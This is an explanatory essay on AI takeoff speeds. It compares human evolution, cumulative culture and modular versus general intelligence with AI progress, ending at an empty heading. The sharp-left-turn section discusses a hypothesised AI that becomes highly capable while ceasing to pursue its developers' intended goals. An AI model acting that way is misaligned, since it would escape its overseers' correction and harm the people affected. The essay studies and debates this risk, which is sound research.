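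Yudkowsky is right that even if human evolution is a poor precedent for a sudden jump in AI capability, it doesn't follow that progress will be smooth. Christiano has to base that expectation on how other technologies developed. But the genetic point shows only that small genetic changes eventually had large effects, which may have taken hundreds of thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to appear.

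*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a related objection by picturing all possible minds as a landscape in which height represents ability. Evolution and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, both move through this landscape in small steps, roughly in whichever nearby direction brings the most improvement. If evolution reached a cliff in intelligence while selecting for something else, a process that follows the steepest rise in intelligence itself should reach cliffs more often. The post counts this as only weak evidence for a sudden jump.

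A reader replied that there may have been no sudden jump in ability. If selection began to favour intelligence only recently, progress since then could have been continuous, and merely fast by evolutionary standards. Fossil evidence on brain size is consistent with this, but it can't show whether ability rose as evenly as brain volume.

### Ngo's two questions

Ngo divided the skills behind human intelligence into general ones such as memory and abstraction, social ones such as recognising faces and reading emotions, and cultural ones such as language, imitation and teaching. He thought chimpanzees had fairly good general and social skills but seriously lacked cultural ones. He then put a rough probability on a yes to each of two questions:

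- Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? (50 per cent)
- Will humans continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems? (30 per cent)

In the comments he explained that a "simple" change was one that moderate selection for culture could bring about in about 100,000 years. Christiano's argument works only if the answer to both questions is yes. If no simple change would have helped, culture would have been hard to reach even if evolution had been selecting for it. If developers overlook simple changes, they may make the same kind of leap as evolution did.

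To answer the first question, Ngo considered why other animals lack advanced culture.

| Possible main explanation | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may leap once other skills are good enough |
| Selection does not directly favour culture | 45% | The human leap may not recur, as Christiano argues |
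| Culture is too complex to acquire without those skills | 15% | Developers may add important skills rapidly once others are in place |

Culture might be of little use to animals that copy one another badly or live in small groups. Ngo cites experiments suggesting that the value of culture rises steeply as copying becomes more accurate. He also cites work by Dunbar suggesting that human brains grew to handle larger groups, where culture would also be more useful.

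Katja Grace of AI Impacts discussed a similar idea with a reader who suspected that general intelligence is useless below roughly the human level. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replied that if so, animals should have either a great deal of it or almost none, as they do with the ability to fly. She thought they ranged across a spectrum instead, though she wasn't sure. Language looks much more like flight. Ngo points out that no other animal has even a simple language, including parrots, which can pronounce words.

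The argument for the second explanation is that culture takes more than one participant. A talent for speaking is useless without a listener, listeners need protection against lies, and speakers need something in return for telling the truth. Selection on individuals might therefore fail to favour language even where it would benefit the whole group. But other kinds of helpful behaviour evolved despite the same difficulty by starting among relatives. Ngo found it hard to see why chimpanzees would evolve altruism but not a simple culture that would have helped them more. He still thought the second explanation most likely, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

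He found the third explanation the hardest to judge. Human infants learn language very easily, and if that ability was built on earlier general skills, chimpanzees may have been nowhere near it. But grammar might reflect patterns of thought that apes already had, in which case it would have needed little further evolution.

### How developers could miss a simple improvement

Ngo was more pessimistic about his second question, partly because researchers have neglected good ideas before. Neural networks now dominate AI, but much of the field dismissed them after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

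Christiano could reply that overlooked ideas rarely cause sharp jumps in other technologies. Ngo thought AI might be different because engineers choose only the general structure and training method of a modern AI system, and the training process determines the rest.

Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as ideas. If one can substitute for the other, steady growth in computing power makes progress smoother even when ideas arrive irregularly. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea found late has a larger effect than it would have had earlier. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from the first situation towards the second as general methods that exploit computing power replaced hand-coded knowledge of particular subjects. He therefore wanted to compare AI with other fields that depend on a rapidly cheapening resource, such as those that use DNA sequencing.

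However, finding an idea later does not always produce a larger jump, measured in years of progress. Suppose performance equals the square root of computing power, and computing power quadruples every year. Performance then doubles every year, so an idea that doubles it is worth one year of progress whenever someone finds it. Now suppose a better idea raises the exponent from 0.5 (the square root) to 0.7. With 100 units of computing power, this idea multiplies performance by 2.5, putting it 1.3 years ahead of the old trend. With a million units, it multiplies performance by 16, putting it 4 years ahead. Ngo's mechanism depends on ideas of the second kind, whose relative advantage grows with computing power.

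Developers also understand little about what happens inside the networks they train, or how training changes them. Ngo thought this made them more likely to miss an important general insight, because their intuitions are only loosely connected to what makes the networks work.

Even developers who know what they want may be unable to train for it because they lack good feedback or a suitable training environment. Ngo's example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI trained it to predict text, which is easy to score, and hoped that more useful skills would follow. A developer who trains for one thing but wants another is in much the same position as evolution, and an ability that nobody trained for directly may appear suddenly. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* also expresses doubt that developers will ever optimise intelligence directly, because they have mostly used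 narrow substitutes for it.

Christiano grants that such leaps happen within a single training run but says they have not affected AI research as a whole. A developer can judge the finished system by how useful it is, whatever the training measured, and change the method next time. Ngo replies that alignment problems have also stayed isolated so far, but that many researchers still expect them to become serious in more general systems.

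Ngo himself acknowledges a further reason to expect smooth progress. People can do the parts of a job that an AI does badly, so an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still be valuable. For example, an AI that is good at only half of a scientist's work can already earn money. A wild animal gets no such help and has to be competent at everything it needs to survive, so a half-formed talent for science would have done little for an ape.

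### Replies to Ngo

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments that evolution and AI developers differ in what they select for, and that Ngo had mistaken this for a difference in competence. He thought there must be simple changes that would make chimpanzees more like humans, since otherwise humans probably wouldn't have evolved. But evolution selected for reproduction, while developers will judge AI by its usefulness. Shah would still expect continuous progress if humans were no better at optimising than evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

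He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity. Years of studying physics make the algebra easy, so the student's ability in algebra shoots up while their ability in physics rises steadily. It would be odd to call the earlier lack of algebra an oversight, since the student was trying to learn physics.

Shah also asked whether a monkey with a mutation for slightly better culture would have more offspring. Ngo's table describes culture as "not very useful" to monkeys, which is ambiguous. If it means that culture doesn't give them more offspring, then selection would not have favoured it, which is close to what Christiano says. Ngo's 40 per cent counts against Christiano only to the extent that a little culture would also have been useless for building a civilisation.

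Shah and Ngo then disagreed about a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys, selecting for progress towards a technological civilisation, until they build one. Shah expected much more continuous progress than in human evolution if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting progress about as abrupt as it was in humans. He added that AI developers might spend long periods looking in the wrong direction while the computing power that a missing idea could exploit kept growing.

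Another commenter combined Ngo's two credences. If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent, which leaves an 85 per cent chance that Christiano's argument fails. Yet Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He said that each further level of detail made him less confident that he was asking the right question, and left out more of the relevant considerations. Christiano's argument could also fail without AI progress being sudden, so the 85 per cent is not the probability of a sudden jump.

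Other readers thought that a yes to the first question might even favour a fast takeoff, since a sudden jump requires a simple change with an enormous effect. Such changes are compatible with Christiano's case only if developers find each one early, while its effect is still small. His argument therefore depends more on Ngo's second question, to which Ngo gave 30 per cent.

### The von Neumann variant

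Christiano's reply to the evolutionary argument might not cover a version that a reader of his essay proposed. People of average IQ have brains about the same size as John von Neumann's but are much worse at making technology. Selection has favoured much the same abilities in all humans, so a difference in selection can't easily explain the gap. If a slight difference between brains matters this much, AI might go from ordinary human ability to genius very quickly.

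Christiano accepted that his reply was somewhat weaker here, because humans have been under more selection for technical ability than chimpanzees have. He thought the inference depended on what causes the variation in human ability. Harmful mutations can produce any level of ability between genius and coma, so if they are the cause, a wide range is little evidence about how hard genius is to design. If people differ because their brains make different trade-offs, the range is evidence about human psychology but not much about AI. He did not think differences in brain size could account for anything like the whole gap.

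Grace illustrated the case of harmful mutations with a yard full of rocket cars. They look alike, but some barely move because a part is broken. An inventor whose first car is only as fast as the slowest of these is still far from building a fast one. The broken car has almost the whole design and can be repaired in an afternoon, but the inventor may need two centuries. Similarly, a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and AI passed the dead person's level of ability long ago without then moving quickly through the human range.

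Harmful mutations keep appearing, and selection keeps removing them. The variation that remains depends on how often these mutations appear, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them. That variation would be the same whether a better brain was easy or hard to design. Grace also thought it would be strange for AI developers, who put so much effort into their best systems, to have an excellent design that performed badly because of an easily fixed fault.

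It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Alexander was generally sympathetic to explanations based on harmful mutations but worried that this one left too much unexplained.

Christiano also looked at how quickly machines have passed through the human range in other skills. Chess programs took a long time to get from weak human play to the best human play, and machines for explicit calculation were also slow to cross the range. Machines crossed it faster in recognising images and speech. He then compared the gap between an ordinary person and von Neumann to running about 50 per cent faster. The land speed record rose by roughly that proportion six times between 1898 and 1964, taking between 1 and 29 years each time. This was quicker than he had expected, and he admitted that it seemed to undermine his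 point, but he did not take the comparison seriously as evidence for or against it.

He eventually guessed that people span a large part of the possible range in about half of all abilities. By the same reasoning, finding such a wide range in technical ability could at most double the odds that intelligence is special.

### Evidence that would move each side

A breeding experiment could test Christiano's explanation. Researchers would take a fast-breeding social animal and select the groups that best built on what earlier groups had learned, keeping the strength of selection constant. If this ability improved steadily from the start, it would seem more likely that the human leap came from selection starting to favour culture. If the ability barely improved for many generations and then shot up, a change in selection could not explain the jump, and the case for a fast takeoff would be stronger.

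Existing experiments show only that related traits can change quickly. Biologists led by Alexander Kotrschal bred guppies for large or small brains, and after two generations the lines differed in brain size by about 9 per cent. Breeders on a Siberian farm selected foxes for tameness alone, yet the pups also became better at following a pointing finger. The fox result supports Christiano's claim that an ability can improve without direct selection for it, but neither experiment involved knowledge that accumulates.

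Field biologists could also answer Shah's question about the monkey by checking whether the best social learners in a wild population raise more young. If they do, and culture still fails to accumulate, a lack of selection is a less convincing explanation. For the von Neumann variant, geneticists would need to measure how much of the difference between people comes from rare harmful mutations.

Christiano said he would be more sympathetic to a fast takeoff if he saw even one new algorithm that suddenly solved typical problems a hundred times faster and had a significant economic effect. A reader had suggested looking for such algorithms, but Christiano knew of none. He said his view would probably change a lot if they were common.

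Ngo's worry about neglected ideas can also be tested. Researchers could collect ideas that people published years before anyone tried them on a large scale, and measure how many months or years ahead of its trend each one put AI's usefulness when someone did. If the lead was usually a few months, Christiano could accept that developers overlook ideas and still expect smooth progress. If it was often many years, and grew with the computing power available, developers would be repeating the pattern that Christiano attributes to evolution.

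## Whether cultural accumulation was a gain that can happen only once

The argument's third premise depends on whether a mind can gain so much from culture more than once. That is a separate question from why apes never acquired human culture, on which Christiano and Ngo disagreed. If humans became powerful by learning to build on one another's knowledge, they already have that ability, and AI systems trained on human writing acquire much of the knowledge it produced. Even an AI far cleverer than any person might then be unable to make a comparable gain.

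### How knowledge accumulates

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, attribute human success mainly to cumulative culture. They point out that intelligent people often die in places where the locals live well. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's naval expedition near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and none of its 129 men survived. Inuit families lived in the same region, using snow houses, harpoons and fur clothing that their elders had taught them to make. The sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they lacked these techniques, which had taken many generations to develop.

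Herrmann and colleagues explain the toddlers' lead on social tasks with their cultural intelligence hypothesis, under which children's social skills appear early and let them acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. The primatologist Carel van Schaik has developed a broader version that covers other animals. He argues that a capable brain is more useful where the young have more chances to learn from others, so evolution favours better individual learners too. If he is right, culture and individual intelligence each increased the value of the other, so they are not rival explanations of human success.

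How much a group can accumulate depends on how accurately its members copy one another, or their transmission fidelity. Suppose one person in each generation learns a skill from someone in the previous generation and copies it correctly with probability *p*. The chain of copies lasts 1/(1 − *p*) copies on average, counting the one that fails. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average from 10 to 20.

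The effect on complicated skills is far greater, because a skill becomes complicated only if it lasts long enough for people to improve it many times. The table is based on an assumed 1 in 20 chance that someone improves the skill after each successful copy.

| Chance of a correct copy | Average length of the chain | Chance of one improvement before the skill dies out | Chance of ten improvements |
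|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 31% | 0.0008% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 49% | 0.08% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 83% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 98% | 82% |

Going from 0.90 to 0.95 makes a skill with ten improvements about 90 times as likely. Real groups do better than a single chain because several pupils can learn from each expert, so one failure matters less.

Lewis and Laland (2012) tested this reasoning with a simulation in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. The simulated group starts with two simple traits out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another simple trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one, and the least useful traits are the most likely to be lost. Small increases in transmission fidelity were enough to produce cumulative culture. Combining traits contributed more than modifying them, and inventing new ones from scratch had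 little effect.

A model of this kind has a clear threshold. If every attempted innovation succeeded, a group with a 45 per cent chance of losing a trait at each step would end with about 500 traits, while a group with a 55 per cent chance would usually end with only a handful. Lewis and Laland treated a lower rate of loss as higher copying fidelity, but did not simulate copying itself. They relied on an earlier model in which traits last exponentially longer as copying becomes more accurate. Their result depends on fidelity working this way, and does not show that it did among hominins.

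*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) simulates brains and social learning evolving together. If the population already relied on learning from others, both social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of social learning exceeded 0.85. If the population began with animals that mostly learned alone, which the paper considers more plausible, fidelity had to be nearly perfect. The first steps towards relying on culture leave such animals worse off, a problem biologists call a fitness valley. This valley could explain why culture took off in only one lineage, and it makes Ngo's simple changes to chimpanzees look less promising. The paper concedes that its assumptions may exaggerate the effect.

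Experiments with people support a link between fidelity and accumulation. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers passed on designs for paper aeroplanes, handaxes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when volunteers could teach or talk to each other, and when groups were larger or only partly connected. Volunteers didn't have to understand why a design worked, as long as they copied successful ones.

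Some researchers think this emphasis on copying is mistaken. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* argues that a general talent for faithful imitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting traditions. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes* describes a rival account in which learners reconstruct much of a skill for themselves. The dispute matters for the third premise because, if learners mostly copy, extra intelligence may add little once copying is accurate enough. If they mostly reconstruct, what they learn depends on how well they understand it, so greater intelligence would keep helping them get more out of culture.

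### The communication threshold

Yudkowsky set out the argument for a one-time gain in 2013, although he rejected it. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but humans are also far more numerous and can share what they learn. Any part of the difference that comes from numbers and communication can't also be due to better brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, a cleverer AI can't gain by crossing it again.

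Human knowledge and technology required both intelligence and culture. Yudkowsky notes that even if implants transferred skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. This shows that culture is not enough without intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence is enough by itself, since no single human brain could have discovered electricity and put it to use.

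His own answer is that humans may be only about 1 per cent of the way over the threshold. A person needs years to pass on a skill, and much of it is lost. AIs might transfer skills perfectly, or run thousands of copies of an Einstein that share their thoughts.

History offers some support for the idea that humans could still improve at passing on culture. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists ways in which culture has made its own transmission more accurate, such as breaking tasks into easier steps. In many hunter-gatherer societies, adults teach by letting children watch, perhaps slowing their movements down. Compulsory schooling came much later, as a response to the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky asks why, if speech was the only threshold that mattered, larger gains followed the printing press than followed speech or writing. This example is less convincing, because China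 was printing books centuries before Europe and did not industrialise first.

Even if humans are barely over the threshold for cultural accumulation, the first 1 per cent of thinking to accumulate may have been worth more than the other 99 will be. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself and sketched a case in which it holds. We can make his case concrete by assuming that a civilisation's achievements equal the number of minds in it times the share of their thinking that accumulates, or one mind's worth if nothing accumulates.

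| Civilisation | Share that accumulates | Achievements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million minds | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 minds | 1% | 10 |
| 100 million minds | 1% | 1 million |
| 1,000 minds | 100% | 1,000 |

A thousand minds that share a little of what they learn achieve more than 100 million that share nothing. But a thousand AIs that share everything they learn achieve only a thousandth as much as 100 million people who share 1 per cent.

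The objection holds only if there are few AIs. A million perfect copies would match the 100 million people, and a developer with enough hardware could run more than that. But the AIs would then overtake humanity by growing in number, and how fast they did so would depend on how quickly developers could add hardware. In this example, perfect sharing is a large advantage but does not produce a sudden jump by itself.

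Yudkowsky adds that every gain is one-time in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He readily believes that hominins crossed thresholds but doubts that all the important ones are in the past. He admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such claims. So the one-time-gain argument removes a reason to expect another leap but doesn't show that there won't be one.

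### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, gave the evolutionary argument a new form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some AI will begin to work well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the sharp left turn because he expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same point. The system would become able to reshape the world but would no longer pursue the goals its developers had trained it to have.

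Human evolution is his main example of both halves of the prediction. Human abilities carried over to new situations. Humans reached the Moon although natural selection had never favored skill at rocket engineering, and they far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But humans did not adopt the goal of leaving many descendants, which selection had favored, and they invented contraception.

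Soares thinks that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so systems that get close to general competence tend to reach it. He does not mean that they get there through self-improvement, which humans did not need. He chose not to argue against an objection he expected, that humans owed their lead to the invention of culture and that nothing inside an existing culture could gain a similar lead over it.

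### Pope's objection

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) developed that answer in detail. An animal's brain changes in an enormous number of small ways as the animal learns, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Only the slight change that natural selection makes to the species' genes carries over. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation learned, so the fast learning inside brains could accumulate across generations.

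Pope estimates the size of the effect by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion times for each step of genetic evolution. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters their culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

These figures are illustrative. They treat a change in one brain as equal to a generation's change in the gene pool, and the one part in 10,000 is a guess. Culture also seems to have changed much more slowly than this for most of prehistory, since the median number of steps in toolmaking only doubled over hundreds of thousands of years. Early hominins may have kept far less of what they learned, or most of it may not have helped them make better tools. The calculation still explains how a great acceleration could happen without a sudden improvement in brains, which Pope thinks improved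 smoothly throughout.

AI developers, Pope argues, never had this bottleneck. They spend most of their computing power on a single large training run and keep the result, rather than putting a model through billions of learning steps, deleting it and then making one small change to its design. They do train each leading model from scratch, but he says that recovering the earlier work would add little, because each new model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, all the earlier ones together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest.

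He concludes that if the cause of the human leap is known, and AI development doesn't share it, forecasters should stop citing evolution. He does not rule out a fast takeoff, because AIs could speed up AI research or gather their own training data, for instance by running rapid biology experiments. But he expects a less abrupt change than the human one, because neither process would suddenly make learning many orders of magnitude faster.

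### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disputes both the logic and the forecast in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He asks readers to imagine that human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people mostly tried to maximise their number of descendants. In that world, he says, it would seem crazy not to worry less about a sharp left turn. The actual history must therefore be at least some evidence for concern.

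Pope replied in a comment under Mowshowitz's post that he thinks the imagined history is close to impossible. Any process that loses nearly everything its learners discover will speed up abruptly once they can pass their discoveries on, whether or not intelligence generally tends to leap. Observing the speedup therefore can't show that such a tendency exists. This is the extreme case of Christiano's limit, because the jump was almost certain either way.

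Mowshowitz agreed that evolution would provide no evidence if its course had been that inevitable, but he doubted it had been. Researchers still dispute how culture accumulates and why other species lack it, so it seems too early to treat the cultural explanation as certain. A forecaster who thinks the explanation is probably correct should still take some evidence from the human case, though much less than Soares does.

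Mowshowitz argues that the two routes to a fast takeoff that Pope allows closely resemble culture. AIs doing AI research are like people working out how to teach others, and AIs collecting training data are like people preparing lessons for children. If AIs could do a human researcher's job at computer speed and in many copies, he sees no reason why progress shouldn't become orders of magnitude faster. AIs would probably take over research jobs a few at a time, but in his view a takeoff lasting a few years is still sharp compared with the millennia of farming or the centuries of industry.

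Much of this is compatible with Pope's position. An AI research boom could be as fast as Mowshowitz fears even if human evolution is not the reason to expect it. Pope also stresses that a sharp left turn requires alignment to break down as well as capabilities to grow, so a fast takeoff alone would not confirm one.

### Byrnes and learning without a teacher

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to be a close guide. But he thinks that Pope left out most of what made culture powerful. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, divides cultural progress into three parts:

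- people generate ideas and pass them on;
- they select the ideas that are true or useful;
- they keep building on the ideas they have selected.

Language models trained on human text clearly take part in the first. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not do the other two together to any significant degree. A model could correct a mistake during a conversation, but the correction did not permanently change the model. Human scientists, by contrast, remove discredited ideas from textbooks, and the next generation learns from the improved versions.

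Pope's comparison has a gap, because developers keep what a model learns in training, but what it works out for a user may be lost when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If models work out a great deal that is new and useful, a way of keeping it could bring gains that are now being lost.

Byrnes illustrates this kind of learning with mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics without having been taught any. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also improved without human examples, but it could use the rules of chess to determine who had won. Software that checks formal proofs can give an AI similar feedback. The mathematicians can learn without such checks because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and their judgement improves with practice. No program can check answers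 as reliably in military strategy, law or business.

Pope had described the same difficulty in his reply to Mowshowitz. An AI can produce many answers, score them and retrain on the best, and this works as long as the scores reflect the quality of the answers. In most subjects the scores eventually stop reflecting it, and the AI learns to get high scores instead of giving better answers.

Byrnes imagines a designer who made humans 100,000 years ago, left them alone and came back today. Their brains would be much the same, but they would now have nuclear weapons and video games. He thinks another 100,000 years would surprise the designer even more, so he does not accept that the human gain was a single step from no science to some. An AI that could do all three parts of cultural progress would likewise keep improving without larger models or better training methods from its developers. He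 would bet that this change would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

Whether an AI that learned on its own would open a gap like the one between humans and apes depends on how much useful learning AI was losing beforehand. Apes had nobody to preserve their discoveries. AI systems work with people who already choose the best results, publish them and put them into later training data, so an AI that learned on its own would replace a slow process instead of starting one. Suppose an AI takes a day to produce an idea, and people take nine days to test it and pass it on. Cutting those nine days to one would reduce the total from ten days to two, making progress five times as fast. This speedup would be large, but it would come gradually if developers automated the work in stages.

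The gain could be much larger if people had time to examine only one in every thousand of AI's ideas, and many of the rest were good. AI would then be losing most of what it learned, as animals do. Perfect copying would not be enough to prevent this, because an AI that copies its knowledge exactly also copies its mistakes. In that case better judgement would help more than better copying, and greater intelligence might well improve judgement.

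### What AIs learning from one another could show

Researchers could adapt the experiments with chains of volunteers to AIs. They would give a group of identical AIs a set of hard problems, let the group leave notes or training examples for its successors, and repeat this for many generations without human help. A second group would get the same computing power but inherit nothing. Comparing the two groups would separate the benefit of accumulated knowledge from the benefit of extra time to think.

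Steady progress in chess or formal proofs would do little to settle the dispute, because the AIs could rely on an outside check instead of their own judgement. The harder test is whether they keep improving in subjects where they have to judge for themselves. Human experts would score the results only afterwards and keep the scores from the AIs. A comment under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* predicted that a language model retrained endlessly on its own output would quickly deteriorate. If the inheriting group levelled off or got worse after a few generations, that prediction would be right for those systems, and people would still be supplying the essential part of the process. If it kept pulling ahead of the other group, the gap Byrnes describes would be opening.

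The same experiment could test the communication threshold. Researchers could let some groups inherit a short summary of their predecessors' work, others the full record, and others the trained model itself. If inheriting more improved results only slightly, most of the benefit would have come from the first small amount of sharing, and the human gain would look mostly unrepeatable. If results improved sharply with each increase, Yudkowsky's claim that humans are barely over the threshold would be much more plausible. Running groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand members would also show whether extra copies add new discoveries or mainly repeat one another's.

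## One general architecture or a bundle of specialised tools

Apes raised among people did not develop the abilities of human adults, so something about human brains must let humans make use of a culture. It could be one general design behind every kind of thinking, or a large collection of tools that each handle one kind of problem.

A single discovery could improve AI more suddenly if its skills rely on one general architecture than if each relies on a specialised tool. Suppose a mind has 100 equally important skills. If they are all separate, making one of them 10 per cent better improves the mind by only 0.1 per cent on average. If they all rely on a shared process, making that process 10 per cent better could improve the whole mind by up to 10 per cent.

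### Hanson's tools and Yudkowsky's icing

Hanson and Yudkowsky began their 2008 debate with Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool. It uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools can advance rapidly when they help to improve one another, but he thought such bursts usually end soon.

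He also listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, and so varies more between competitors. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list, so they differed over whether minds have a lumpy design.

Hanson thought that most of a mind's power lies in what it knows. He believed AI researchers overrated clever architectures and underrated content, so he admired Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Facts and skills accumulate piece by piece, and no single piece makes much difference.

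Yudkowsky compared the chimpanzee brain to a cake and what is special about human brains to the icing. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he gave a rough recipe as an illustration, without claiming that it was the actual list of ingredients. Chimpanzees already have perception, some imagination, concepts, and memory for events and for skills, and adding some ability to reflect on all this gives a human.

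His main evidence is the range of things people can learn. Building the first nuclear plant required physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which none of our ancestors had faced, so evolution can't have supplied a separate tool for each. This is a good argument against the idea that we have a tool for every modern subject, but a weaker one against the idea that people combine a set of older tools in new ways, with a great deal of help from culture.

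Yudkowsky also thought the shared design was complex. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described general intelligence as a system of specialised processes that depend on one another. He took his starting point from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, the best-known advocates of the view that the mind is a bundle of tools. A mind with many specialised parts can therefore still behave as a single design if the parts are of little use alone.

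### Modules in animal minds

The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby argue that when a species faces the same problem for many generations, natural selection tends to produce a dedicated solution, or module. Massive modularity is the thesis that the whole mind consists of modules.

Animals provide clear examples of specialised abilities. Some birds that store food have an excellent memory for places without being cleverer in other ways. A digger wasp measures a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside, and if interrupted, it has to begin the whole sequence again.

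There are also theoretical reasons to expect modules. A general-purpose mind has to work out which facts are relevant and choose among an enormous number of possible actions, quickly enough to survive. A module avoids these problems by responding to one kind of information in one way. Modules may also evolve more easily, because adding one need not disturb the others.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) point out in *The evolution of general intelligence* that these reasons are less decisive than they look. Researchers have rarely matched a specialised behaviour to its own unit of brain tissue, even in invertebrates, and new abilities seem mostly to reuse existing tissue. Natural selection can also guide a general learner instead of replacing it. Human infants prefer to look at faces, for example, and young orangutans avoid objects they have not seen their mothers or other familiar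 orangutans handle. These biases narrow what the animal considers without fixing what it learns.

Part of the dispute is about what "module" means. Many supporters of massive modularity now use the word so broadly that it covers specialised learning systems and allows for central control. A mind that is modular in this sense can also have general intelligence.

### The case for a general factor

In people, scores on different mental tests are all positively correlated. If every skill had its own module, we would expect little correlation between scores. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a single number, *g*, which typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in test performance. Burkart and colleagues reviewed whether other animals show anything similar, and the table gives some of the main results.

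| Subjects | One general factor? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, in many separate studies | Usually | It typically explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variation |
| 99 chimpanzees | Yes | About 53 per cent heritable, and stable when 86 of them took the tests again two years later |
| 106 chimpanzees and 105 toddlers | No | Two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children |
| 62 primate species, compared by recorded behaviour such as tool use and innovation | Yes | It explains 65 per cent of the variation and rises with brain size |
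| 99 apes and monkeys from seven species | No | Species and type of task explain most of the variation |

The third row comes from the children and chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested in 2007. The tests showed no general factor even in the children, although a general factor is one of the best-established results in human psychology. The same tests are therefore only weak evidence that chimpanzees lack one. The ape samples are also small. Psychologists needed data on thousands of people to reach near-agreement about human intelligence, and nobody can test thousands of apes.

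The mouse experiments are more convincing because they go beyond correlations. Mice with a high general score also did better on separate tests of reasoning, such as finding an efficient way to search a maze. Training their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) raised the score. Differences in fearfulness, eyesight or fitness did not explain the score.

Critics object to inferring how minds work from test scores. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction that reveals little about how thinking works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make the same objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

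Animals' scores on different tests can be correlated without a general ability. For example, if some mice in a laboratory are ill, they will do worse on every test, so the scores will be correlated even if each skill has its own module. Correlations can also develop as an animal grows. Burkart and colleagues describe a model by van der Maas and others in which mental skills start out independent, but improving one helps improve others, much as reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. By adulthood all the scores are correlated, although no central ability ever existed.

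Other critics accept the general factor but doubt the explanation for it. Burkart and colleagues accept van Schaik's cultural theory that selection for learning from others also improved individual learning. Whiten (2017) replies in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* that an animal that can copy a solution has less need to think of one. Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2017) agree in *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and machines* that many animals have general intelligence, but they want a theory that covers all of them and also predicts when a machine will have it.

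If mice have some general intelligence, it did not first appear in humans. That fits Yudkowsky's image of a cake that is mostly old. But it gives less support to the idea that the human lineage acquired generality suddenly, since humans may just have much more of an ability that mammals have had for tens of millions of years.

Burkart and colleagues also offer a way to reconcile Hanson with Yudkowsky. A skill that takes effort to learn can become fast and automatic with practice, as algebra and chess do. They call such a skill a secondary module because it works much like an evolved one but varies from person to person. Hanson could therefore be right that an adult mind is full of specialised tools, even if Yudkowsky is right that a single learning process built them. How fast AI improves would then depend on whether developers mainly lack content or better learning methods.

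### The generality threshold

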